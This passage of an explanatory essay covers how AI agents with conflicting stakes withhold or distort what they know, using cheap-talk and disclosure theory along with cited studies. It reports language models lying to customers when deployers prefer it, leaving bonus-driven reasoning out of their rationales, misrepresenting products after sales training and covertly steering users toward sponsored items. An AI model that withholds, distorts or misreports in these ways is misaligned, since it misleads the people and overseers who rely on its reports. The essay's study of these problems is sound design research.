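# When AI agents with conflicting stakes withhold what they know: designing and judging ways to pool their information

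## What withholding is, and what must be known before it can be predicted

Pooling information means combining evidence that several parties hold separately into one answer. This becomes hard when the parties have a stake in the answer, because some of them do better by withholding part of what they know. Economists have long studied this problem in markets and firms. It now also arises with AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that read documents, use tools and report to a person or another program. Firms split work among several agents and act on their reports. The problem also arises in debate, a proposed method of AI oversight in which two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question and a weaker judge decides. The judge depends on what the two systems choose to bring up.

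Suppose a firm asks two AI agents whether to release a payment app. It rewards the launch agent when the app ships and the defect agent for each defect it finds. The launch agent has run a stress test in which the app charged some customers twice under heavy load. The defect agent has filed three crash reports, then repeated the tests on a second machine, where nothing crashed. The manager who must decide has seen neither the stress test result nor the repeat result. Both matter to the decision, but each agent has a reason to withhold its own. Reporting the double charges would delay the launch, and reporting the clean repeat would lose the defect agent its credit for the three crashes.

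Private information, such as the failed stress test, is what one agent knows and the others, or the decision-maker, do not. A stake, such as the reward for shipping, is what an agent gains or loses by the group's conclusion or decision, apart from any reward for accuracy. Withholding means not reporting relevant private information, or reporting it too late or too vaguely to be useful. Distortion means reporting something other than what one believes or observed, as the launch agent would if it wrote that the app had passed. The sender is the agent that holds information and speaks. The receiver is the party that listens and decides, here the manager.

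*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains why a firm can have this problem even with software it runs itself. Each agent has its own context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take in at once, so a supervisor does not have what the agents below it have read. Their reasoning is often hidden too, or reaches the supervisor only as an explanation written afterwards. The firm could demand every log, but checking them all is expensive, and avoiding that expense was much of the reason to delegate.

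### Four behaviours that look alike from outside

Suppose the manager reads the launch agent's report and finds nothing usable about double charges. The agent may have left the failure out because mentioning it would stop the launch, which is strategic silence. It may have written that "some edge cases remain under load", which is true but too vague to act on. It may have lied and reported a pass. Or it may have had no motive and just failed to send the result.

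To tell these apart, one needs to know what the agent knew. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes test environments designed to make this possible. In one, a model plays a car seller with a private list of the car's material defects. The researchers also have the list, so they can see what the seller leaves out. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) compares the private notes that trading agents write to their future selves with their public messages. A difference between the two shows that something stayed private, but not why.

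A false statement can also come from ignorance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this with a benchmark called KnownLieBench. Before a customer-service conversation, the researchers ask the same model a neutral question: given the policy and the record, what does the firm owe this customer? They score lies only when the model answered correctly.

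A failure to share information is easy to overlook when there is no motive behind it, yet it can keep a group from choosing well. In the hidden-profile task used in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a group of people can find the best option only if its members share what each alone knows. For AI agents, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It describes a game in which ten copies of a model each needed information that others held. Sending information carried no penalty, the sender kept its copy, and every agent was instructed to maximize the group's revenue. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered all requests, groups running on OpenAI's o3 model completed 95 percent of the tasks that perfect play would have completed. When software made the requests and the agents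 only had to answer them, the figure was 15 percent. The agents could do the work, but they did not pass on what they held, even though they had nothing to gain by keeping it. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a designer should not infer from an agent's silence that it has a stake in withholding. If the agent merely lacked a clear procedure, changing its incentives would address the wrong problem.

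### Beliefs, equilibrium and payment for accuracy

To predict strategic silence, we first need to know how a report would change the receiver's belief. Suppose 20 in 100 apps like this one have a serious payment fault. The stress test catches the fault 90 percent of the time, but it also fails 10 percent of sound apps. Of the 100 apps, 18 faulty ones and 8 sound ones fail. A manager who hears that the app failed should raise their belief that it has the fault from 20 percent to 18 in 26, or about 69 percent. This update follows Bayes' rule, which means keeping only the cases consistent with the report and calculating what share of them have the fault.

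Suppose the manager ships whenever that belief is below 50 percent, and the launch agent earns 10 points if the app ships and nothing if it does not. If the agent reports the failure, the belief rises to 69 percent, the manager holds the release, and the agent earns nothing. If the agent instead says nothing whatever the test shows, the manager learns nothing from the silence, stays at 20 percent, and ships, so the agent earns 10 points. The agent would lose those points by reporting a failure, and the manager can do no better than ship at a belief of 20 percent. These strategies form an equilibrium, which means that no agent gains by changing only its own strategy.

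An equilibrium may benefit only the sender. Over 100 such releases, this manager ships 20 faulty apps, and honest reports would have stopped 18 of them. The equilibrium can also break down if the manager accepts less risk. A manager who ships only when the probability of a fault is below 10 percent would hold the app after silence. An agent with a passed test would then gain by showing the result, provided the manager can verify it, because a pass lowers the manager's estimate of that probability to under 3 percent. Silence in every case would therefore no longer be an equilibrium.

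The obvious remedy is to pay for accuracy. A proper scoring rule is a payment for forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected payment. The quadratic rule is the standard example, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the mathematics, credits it to a 1950 paper by Brier. The agent reports a probability $r$ that the app has the fault. Later the firm learns the answer $x$, which is 1 if the fault exists and 0 if it does not, and charges the agent $(r-x)^2$. An agent that believes the probability is $p$ expects to pay

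$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(r-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the agent's uncertainty and does not depend on its report. The term $(r-p)^2$ is the expected penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when $r=p$. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI forecasters with this rule, relies on this property. If a launch agent believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.2, its expected penalty is 0.25 higher than if it had reported honestly.

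That 0.25 is small next to the 10 points for shipping. The rule makes honesty the best policy for an agent with no stake, but its formula leaves out any stake the agent does have. The rule also scores only a number, so an agent can honestly report 0.7 without mentioning the double charges.

### Where an AI agent's stake comes from

The firm in the release case set both rewards itself. More often, a designer has to find out what an agent's stake is, and the easiest place to look is the prompt. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, the researchers told some agents that the board had set a hard revenue target of $20,000, that missing it meant replacement, and that they could decide how to reach it. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues instructed trading and bargaining agents to maximize their own gains. They also point out that a buyer's agent may need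 to know that its user would pay up to $1,000, but that the seller's agent should not learn this. An agent that withholds such information is doing its job, so a designer who pools reports from agents representing different people should expect withholding of this kind.

A stake can also come from context, without an instruction to favour anyone. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. Cutting it would raise short-term income, on which the chief executive's $250,000 bonus depended. Two sentences in the prompt set whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and every version included an instruction to be objective. When the company was about to miss the bonus target, models that reported to the chief executive moved 8.1 points towards cutting on a 100-point scale, compared with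 4.3 points for models that reported to the auditor. That difference is modest and only borderline significant, and three of the eight models did not move towards cutting when they reported to the chief executive. A follow-up that kept the reporting line fixed gives stronger support. Models shifted by 12.2 points when the bonus went to their own boss and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

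One trial from that study looks very much like withholding. In its reasoning, the model worked out that the cut would secure the bonus and added that the bonus should not drive the decision. The rationale it gave the chief executive included neither point. So and Imas do not claim to know why the model left them out.

Training is harder to inspect because the reward doesn't appear in the prompt. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent in one model and from 2.28 to 2.41 percent in the other, even though both were instructed to stay truthful. These increases are small, but they were an unrequested side effect of training the models to sell better. Developers can also train for secrecy on purpose. *Loyal Agents* (2026) sets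 out a reward equal to the value of the completed task minus a penalty for private details that an opponent could recover from the agent's message. An agent trained this way might also withhold information in a setting where its designer wants it to share everything.

The firm that deploys the agent is behind both its prompt and its training. In KnownLieBench, the agent learned privately that the company preferred not to give customers what it owed them, but it had no instruction to lie. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied in the scored cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. People may not notice when an agent is serving its deployer's interest. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With a persuasive chat agent, 61.2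 percent picked a sponsored title, compared with 22.4 percent with ordinary search placement, and most participants detected no steering.

### In what sense a model has preferences

Saying that an agent has a stake assumes that it prefers one outcome to another. On one literal reading, a model's preferences are the rewards it received in training. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a study of how to set rules for AI agents with unknown aims and abilities, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) see a difficulty with this reading. Training first rewards a model for predicting text and then modifies those rewards in complicated ways, so what the finished model pursues is opaque. A more demanding literal reading holds that the model has desires in the ordinary sense. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have robust internal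 representations of the world. Desires would also require sufficiently stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether the models have these.

The "as if" reading requires only that a model's choices be coherent and stable. An observer can then describe them as if the model were maximizing something, and "preference" is shorthand for that pattern. Bergemann and colleagues add that the pattern usually depends on the instructions. On this reading, the launch agent and the defect agent could be the same model with different prompts and still have opposed preferences.

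Researchers can test whether such a description works. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 different questions about each of 500 cases, from settings that included kidney screening and the bluffing game Werewolf. They used some of the answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers. The predictions were good for highly capable models. The strongest model tested also came closest to acting on the payoffs stated in the prompt, which is some reason to take written stakes seriously.

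Preferences are a less reliable basis for prediction. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that language models' choices among outcomes reveal coherent value systems. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced this coherence and then tested whether the preferences could motivate models. They told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model had ranked high beat texts written for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Texts written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8 percent of their comparisons. The experiment measured writing quality, so it does not settle how a stake affects disclosure, but it suggests that a designer cannot count on a model to respond when offered an outcome it says it prefers.

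Observation alone will not settle the matter either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and that different combinations of them can predict the same behaviour. A launch agent that omits a failed stress test may want the launch to go ahead, or may not have understood that the failure mattered. For design purposes the "as if" reading seems sufficient, provided someone has checked that the particular stake affects the particular model's behaviour.

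### What a designer must establish first

Five facts decide which predictions and remedies apply.

1. Who knows what. The manager need not know the result of the stress test, but should know that the launch agent ran one. Silence about a test that nobody knows of arouses no suspicion.
2. Who gains from which conclusion, and how much. The answer has to cover training and the deploying firm as well as the prompt. Two agents with opposed prompts may still share an interest in pleasing the company that runs them both.
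3. What the receiver can check. "The app is ready" is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and that nobody can verify. A log that the manager can match against the test server is checkable evidence: the agent can hide it but cannot fake it.
4. Whether anyone ever learns the truth. The quadratic rule needs an outcome to score against. If the manager holds the release, no customer pays twice, and the firm may never find out how the app would have done.
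5. Who decides, and by what rule. It may be a manager, a vote among the agents, or a judge who understands less than they do. The launch agent's silence was worth 10 points only because the truth would have carried the manager past 50 percent. Had the failed test raised the belief from 20 to 40 percent, the app would have shipped anyway, and the agent could have reported the failure at no cost to itself.

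## Predicting what agents will say when their claims cannot be checked

So far, the launch agent has wanted the app shipped whatever its stress test showed. The manager can learn nothing from such an agent's uncheckable claims. If some phrase persuaded the manager to ship, the agent would use it whether the test passed or failed, so the manager would have no reason to believe it. Often the conflict is milder. Suppose the manager instead decides what share of customers gets the app in the first week. The launch agent wants a wider release than the manager would choose, but it also loses if an overloaded app reaches everyone. Because their interests partly overlap, the agent's uncheckable claims can carry some information. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much.

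### How much an interested sender can convey

In the textbook version of their model, a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1 describes the truth, which here is the release share that would be best for the firm. The agent knows $\omega$ from its tests, while the manager knows only that every value is equally likely. The agent sends a cheap-talk message, and the manager then chooses a share $a$. The manager's loss is $(a-\omega)^2$ and the agent's is $(a-\omega-b)^2$, where the agent's bias $b$ is how much wider than $\omega$ it wants the release to be.

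Full honesty is not an equilibrium. If an agent has a bias of 0.12, the true value is 0.40, and the manager believes every report, the agent would report 0.52 and get exactly the release it wants. A manager who knew the bias would subtract 0.12, and the agent would then gain by adding 0.24. *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game* (Minozzi and Woon, 2018) describes how, when the scale has a maximum, the exaggeration grows until every report is at that maximum and conveys no information.

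Vaguer messages can stop the escalation. Suppose the agent has only two messages, "small release" and "large release", and the manager answers them with shares $a_1$ and $a_2$. The agent wants $\omega+b$, so it picks the message that brings the closer share, which is "small" when $\omega+b$ is below the midpoint between the two shares and "large" when it is above. This splits the possible truths into two intervals. An agent that wants slightly more than the small release can get more only by asking for the large one, which may overshoot by more than the small one falls short. The same reasoning applies with more messages, and Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

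The length of the intervals follows from the agent's indifference at each cut-off. Call the cut-offs $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_N=1$. The manager's best response to an interval is its midpoint, so $a_j=(t_{j-1}+t_j)/2$. An agent whose truth is exactly $t_j$ must find the shares on either side equally good, which puts its ideal halfway between them:

$$t_j+b=\frac{a_j+a_{j+1}}{2}=\frac{t_{j-1}+2t_j+t_{j+1}}{4}.$$

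Rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1}-t_j=(t_j-t_{j-1})+4b.$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. An agent that wants the action too high is therefore least informative when it makes high claims. If the first interval has length $\ell_1$, the lengths add up to 1 when $N\ell_1+2bN(N-1)=1$. Since $\ell_1$ has to be positive, $2bN(N-1)$ must be less than 1, and the largest possible number of intervals is

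$$N(b)=\left\lceil -\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1+\tfrac2b}\,\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

With $b=0.12$ the formula gives two intervals, of lengths $(1-0.48)/2=0.26$ and 0.74. The manager releases the app to 13 percent of customers after "small" and to 63 percent after "large". At the cut-off of 0.26 the agent wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. An interval of length $\ell$ adds $\ell^3/12$ to the manager's expected loss, so the total is $(0.26^3+0.74^3)/12$, or about 0.035. With no communication there is one interval of length 1 and the loss is $1/12$, or about 0.083, while with full honesty the loss would be zero.

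The agent is worse off too. Its expected loss is the manager's plus $b^2$, or about 0.050 here, compared with 0.014 if it were always honest and the manager always believed it. It would do better on average if it could commit to honesty, but it can't, because in each single case it gains by exaggerating if the manager believes it.

Whatever the bias, there is also an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which nothing is communicated. If the manager ignores every message, the agent has no reason to base its messages on the tests, and if the messages are unrelated to the tests, the manager is right to ignore them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture notes, states that such an equilibrium exists in every game where messages don't directly affect payoffs. In the release case, babbling is the only equilibrium once $b$ reaches 0.25, because two intervals no longer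 fit. With a smaller bias, the parties may babble even though they could do better. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the sender learns the truth, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. That is a reason to hope for it, but nothing in the model forces the parties to reach it.

### People reveal more than the theory allows

The standard laboratory test comes from *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006). Students played in pairs. The sender saw a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, sent the receiver a message about it, and wanted the receiver to choose a number a fixed amount above the true one. As that amount grew, messages became less informative, as the theory predicts, but they remained more informative than any equilibrium permits. When the amount was 4, the only equilibrium was babbling, in which messages have no correlation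 with the truth, but the observed correlation was 0.39.

The working-paper version, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), breaks down the senders' behaviour by student. Among the 32 students who played 31 rounds at the largest bias, two mostly told the truth as senders, eight reported the true number plus their bias, and ten said 9 whatever number they had seen. Four chose the messages that worked best against the receivers they faced, and eight fitted no pattern. The students did not move towards equilibrium with practice.

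The extra truth did not help the receivers much. By Cai and Wang's calculation, a receiver who believed every message in those rounds would have earned 58 points a round on average, one who ignored them all 72, and one who interpreted them in the best possible way 77. The actual receivers averaged about 66, less than they would have earned by ignoring the messages.

Other laboratories have found the same over-communication. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found it among Taiwanese subjects. Wang, Spezio and Camerer, in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, found it while tracking senders' eyes, and calculated that receivers could have earned 16 to 21 percent more by using the eye movements along with the messages. Minozzi and Woon describe interval strategies as "conspicuously absent" from the experimental evidence, because people exaggerate instead. The formula therefore predicts how communication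 changes with the bias better than it predicts what any one person will say.

### Language models state the truth plus their bias

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in the sender's position. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt gave the true value to six decimals, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message. Some prompts told the model to maximize its own payoff, some stressed honesty, and some did neither. The study used five levels of bias, including zero, and 200 true values for each combination of model, bias and prompt type. With later additions, it collected 39,569 messages.

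The researchers fitted a statistical decoder to pairs of messages and true values and used its estimate as the receiver's action, so no second player read these messages. They measured how much the messages reveal on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The last column below leaves out Llama-3.3-70B because 16 percent of its messages broke the required format.

| Bias $b$ | Most intervals possible | Receiver's loss in that equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
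|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows. They stated the truth plus their bias, $\omega+b$, as eight of Cai and Wang's students had. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

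To test whether the models were unable to play the equilibrium or just not inclined to, Hasani Balyani and colleagues added a hint saying that equilibrium messages name intervals and how many intervals there are. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent, and the four models without reasoning never did.

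The researchers nearly missed this because their original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line to all of them. That worked for bare numbers, but under the hint it read "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact equilibrium boundaries in 80 percent of its messages, yet the decoder scored it as a sender with only two intervals. The corrected decoder, which handles each type of message separately and takes a stated range at its midpoint, put the information at 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. The researchers also checked the wording of each message directly, without fitting, and the percentages above come from that check. Anyone who scores agents' reports by software could make the same mistake and conclude that agents are withholding information when they have only changed format.

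The results with the hint show that the models can produce the right intervals, but not that they can work them out, since the formula is standard and very probably in the training data. In a further test, the researchers gave the models a number of intervals that was two too high, more than any equilibrium could have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named a true equilibrium interval in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. The other models did so in 2 percent at most, and GPT-5.5 often used the false count, sending labels such as "Interval 9".

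No reasoning model adopted the intervals without the hint, although the models generally understood the conflict. When asked for the receiver's ideal action and their own, they gave both correctly in 41 of 45 trials. This does not show that they turned down a profitable deception, because the researchers fitted the decoder to whatever a model habitually sent, which cancelled out any regular exaggeration. At a bias of 0.12, the sender lost about 0.014 by sending truth plus bias and would have lost about 0.050 with the interval strategy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show what these models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

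### When the receiver can subtract the exaggeration

A manager can correct an agent that always reports the truth plus 0.12 by subtracting 0.12, but only if the manager knows both the size and the direction of the bias. Suppose the launch agent's bias is equally likely to be $+0.12$ or $-0.12$, and only the agent knows which. For example, it might be rewarded for sign-ups or for keeping complaints down. It reports the truth plus its bias, as the models did.

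A report of 0.50 now means that the true value is either 0.38 or 0.62, with equal probability. The manager's best response is to act on 0.50, which is wrong by 0.12 every time, for a loss of 0.0144. A manager who assumes that the agent wants a wide release and subtracts 0.12 is right half the time and wrong by 0.24 the other half. The expected loss is then 0.0288, twice the loss without the correction. The manager can infer the direction of the bias from the report only near the ends of the scale, where one of the two possible true values would fall below 0 or above 1.

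A loss of 0.0144 is still well below the 0.035 of the two-interval equilibrium, so an agent that kept to this habit would remain useful. The larger problem is that the agent now has an incentive to exaggerate. Exaggerating gained it nothing when the manager knew its bias, but now the manager acts on the report without adjusting it, and over most of the scale the agent gets exactly the release it wants. An agent that learns from its payoffs would find that exaggerating gets it better results.

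Some evidence from people suggests that hidden preferences make communication worse over time. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private preferences reported to one receiver. The senders exaggerated from the start, the exaggeration grew, and communication broke down. Because the senders were also competing, hidden preferences may not have been the only cause of the breakdown.

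### Agents trained on the payoff

The models in the benchmark read about the payoff in a prompt. Agents that have learned from the payoff itself might behave differently. Two simulation studies address this, using simple learning programs rather than language models.

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained a sender and a receiver together. The pair settled close to the most informative equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model, so they communicated about as much as the model permits.

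Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, trained only the sender. Their receiver knew the sender's current strategy at every step and gave the best response to it. They proved that learning never settles down when the sender is biased. In their simulations, the sender used one message for every truth above some threshold. Below the threshold it revealed almost everything, but the meanings of its messages kept shifting. The sender gained by using the message that had stood for the next value up, the receiver adjusted, and the sender moved up again. Both sides earned more than in the best equilibrium.

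Training an agent on a biased payoff doesn't necessarily make it silent, and can even leave the receiver better informed than the theory predicts. But this better result depends on the receiver always knowing the current code. A manager who applied last month's correction to this month's reports would release the app too widely.

### Estimating the bias and reading the reports

The bias is the gap between the action the agent would choose and the one the receiver would choose if both knew the same facts. A designer who sets the rewards can calculate it. Suppose the launch agent bears the same loss as the firm, $(a-\omega)^2$, and also earns a bonus of $0.24a$ for a wide release. It then prefers a share of $\omega+0.12$, so the bias is 0.12, half the bonus rate. The firm can halve the bonus to $0.12a$ on its own, which cuts the bias to 0.06, allows three intervals, and lowers the manager's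 equilibrium loss from 0.035 to 0.019.

When the stake comes from training or from an unknown party, the designer has to work from the agent's record. They can plot its past reports against the truth, but only where the truth came out later. Points that run parallel to the line of truthful reports but above it indicate that the agent exaggerates by a constant amount, which the designer can subtract. Flat steps mean that the agent reveals only the interval in which the truth lies. The plot shows the agent's habit, which may differ from its bias. An agent that learns may change its habit once the manager starts correcting for it, so the designer has to repeat the estimate.

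However precise its wording, a report is informative only to the extent that it changes when the truth changes. In the two-interval equilibrium, the agent could say "0.63" for every truth above 0.26, and the message would carry no more information than "large release". Ten of Cai and Wang's students did something similar when they always said 9.

Agents are more likely to be openly vague when false statements are penalized and vague ones are not. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The penalty can come from audits, the effort of falsifying something, or an aversion to lying. For an AI agent, log checks may serve as audits, and honesty training may create something like an aversion to lying. Both discourage a false "the app passed" but not a vague "some edge cases remain under load", so a designer should probably expect coarse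 reports from an agent that is trained for honesty or audited, and exaggerated ones from an agent that must give a bare number and faces no check. Asking for a number is usually better if the manager has a record to calibrate it against. Once the bias reaches a quarter of the scale, the model gives no reason to rely on the agent's word, whether vague or numeric, and the manager needs verifiable evidence or a second agent with the opposite bias.

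## Using checkable evidence so that silence tells against the silent

Others can learn little from the launch agent's claims once its bias is large, but its stress test also produced a log, which the agent can hide but not fake. Under the right conditions, that lets others learn everything the agent knows, even if it wants the widest possible release regardless of what the test showed.

### How silence unravels

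Suppose the log shows that the app can serve 80, 50 or 20 percent of customers without faults, and the manager considers the three results equally likely. The manager releases the app to whatever share they expect it to handle. If the agent never showed its log, the manager would learn nothing from its silence and would release the app to 50 percent of customers, the average of the three results.

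An agent with the 80 percent log does better by showing it. Once the manager expects this, the manager infers that a silent agent holds one of the other two logs and releases to only 35 percent. An agent with the 50 percent log now gains 15 points by showing it. That leaves only the 20 percent log unshown, so the manager releases to 20 percent when an agent is silent, and the agent with the worst log gains nothing by hiding it. Economists call this process unraveling.

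Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but may not misreport them. He notes that Sanford Grossman gave essentially the same argument in work on warranties. The proof begins with the fact that an agent can always show everything, so in equilibrium it never gets a smaller release than its evidence supports. Because the manager's estimates are right on average and no agent gets too little, no agent can get too much.

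The result also covers vague but true reports. If the agent states that the app can handle "at least 20 percent", the manager assumes exactly 20 percent, because an agent with a better log would have said so. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's data points. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. A manager with little time, or a receiving model with a limited context window, could adopt the same rule.

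Unraveling depends on five conditions:

- The manager knows that the agent has the log.
- Showing the log costs the agent nothing.
- The manager knows which way the agent wants to push the decision. An agent that was equally likely to want a wide or a narrow release would hide the 20 percent log in one case and the 80 percent log in the other. The manager would still answer silence with 50 percent, and neither kind of agent would gain by disclosing.
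- The manager is sceptical and assumes that an agent withholds only bad news.
- The manager's response is finely graded. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that when the receiver only says yes or no, senders with good evidence may not mind looking the same as somewhat worse ones, as long as the answer is yes. In the original release case, the manager shipped after silence, so even an agent with a passed test had no reason to show it.

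### When the agent may have nothing to show

The first condition often fails, because the manager may not know whether the launch agent ever ran the test. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye studied this problem among company managers who withhold earnings forecasts. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so one with bad news can pass for uninformed. Jung and Kwon extended the model in 1988.

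Let $x$ be the share of customers the app can handle, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A log exists with probability $p$, and an agent without one cannot prove that it has none. Call the manager's estimate after silence $t$. An agent with a log shows it if $x$ is above $t$ and hides it otherwise. Silence then comes partly from agents without a log, who have weight $1-p$ and an average quality of $1/2$, and partly from agents hiding a log below $t$, who have weight $pt$ and an average of $t/2$. The manager's estimate must equal the average over both groups:

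$$t=\frac{(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12+pt\cdot\tfrac t2}{(1-p)+pt}.$$

Multiplying out gives

$$pt^2+2(1-p)t-(1-p)=0.$$

If we write $s$ for $\sqrt{1-p}$, the positive solution is

$$t=\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

With $p=0.75$, $s$ is 0.5 and the threshold is one third. Of 100 releases, 25 have no log. Of the 75 with a log, 25 have one below the threshold, which the agent hides. The releases with no log average 0.50 and those with a hidden log average 0.17, so the manager's estimate of 0.33 after silence is correct on average. An agent whose log shows 0.10 gets an estimate of 0.33 by hiding it.

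With $p=0.96$, $s$ is 0.2 and the threshold falls to one sixth. Of every 100 releases, 4 have no log and another 16 have a bad log that agents hide. Even at $p=0.99$, agents hide every log below one eleventh. A designer therefore gets limited benefit from making evidence very likely, but not certain, to exist.

In this example $s$ is also the overall frequency of silence, and $1-s$ is the share of silences that hide something. As evidence becomes more common, agents go silent less often, but each silence is more likely to hide something. If the model fits, a manager who hears nothing in 20 of 100 releases can infer that the agent is hiding a log in about 16 of those 20.

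In Dye's model, an agent that shows its one log has shown everything. An agent with many pieces of evidence can show some and hide the rest. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) models a chain of senders who pass verifiable signals to their successors. A sender who shows one more good signal also leads others to suspect one more run of hidden bad signals. As communication becomes easier, this suspicion grows and the senders become more selective. The defect agent's three crash reports pose a similar problem, because readers can't tell from them how many other runs ended without a crash.

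### Costly disclosure and trusting receivers

Disclosure can take up an agent's time or expose details that its user wants to keep private. Suppose the manager is certain that the log exists, but showing it lowers the agent's payoff by $c$. Agents then hide logs whose quality is below a threshold $T$. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the condition that the payoff from disclosing at the threshold, $T-c$, must equal the average quality of the hidden logs. In the example that average is $T/2$, so $T=2c$. If $c=0.10$, agents hide every log below 0.20.

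The two problems add to each other. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a version of Jung and Kwon's equation that includes a disclosure cost. With $p=0.75$ and $c=0.10$, the threshold is 0.44, compared with 0.33 when disclosure is free.

Costs do not always prevent full disclosure, though. Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can occur despite a fixed cost when very bad outcomes are common enough, because the receiver then infers such a bad outcome from silence that senders disclose anyway. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), receivers interpret disclosures with some error. Full disclosure is then still possible when costs are small, and at higher costs there is an equilibrium in which raising the cost leads to more disclosure. Cutting the cost of disclosure is still the sensible first step for a designer, but these results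 are a reason to measure its effect.

Scepticism can fail too, especially with human receivers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average, which suggests that senders withheld information because doing so benefited them.

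Treating silence as no news can do a lot of damage. If every agent has a log but the manager responds to silence with 0.50, agents will hide every log below 0.50. The hidden logs average 0.25, so on average the manager releases the app to twice as many customers as it can handle. Jin and colleagues found this problem when there was no repeated feedback, so a firm might reduce it by showing managers afterwards what agents had withheld.

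### Why a fine for lying leaves omission alone

Punishing false reports, the first step most firms worried about dishonesty would take, can deter lies without making silence less attractive. Suppose the launch agent's log shows 0.10 and the manager uses 0.33 if the agent says nothing. The agent could claim 0.90 without showing the log. If the manager checks half of such claims and the agent loses 2 points for a false one, the expected penalty is 1 point, and the lie is worth at most $0.90-1=-0.10$. Honest disclosure is worth 0.10 and silence 0.33, so the agent stays silent. Raising the penalty to 200 points makes the lie worse but doesn't change the value of silence or honesty.

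*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested language models under a penalty of this kind. In its game, MixTalk, a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. The receiver can check half of them with tools, but some tools are unreliable, and it may make only two to eight checks. It then estimates every fact, earning more for accuracy and less for each check it made. The sender earns more for accurate estimates of some facts and for high estimates of others, and loses a little for each fact it states. If a fully reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its whole reward for that round. Leaving a fact out carries no penalty and avoids the deduction for stating it.

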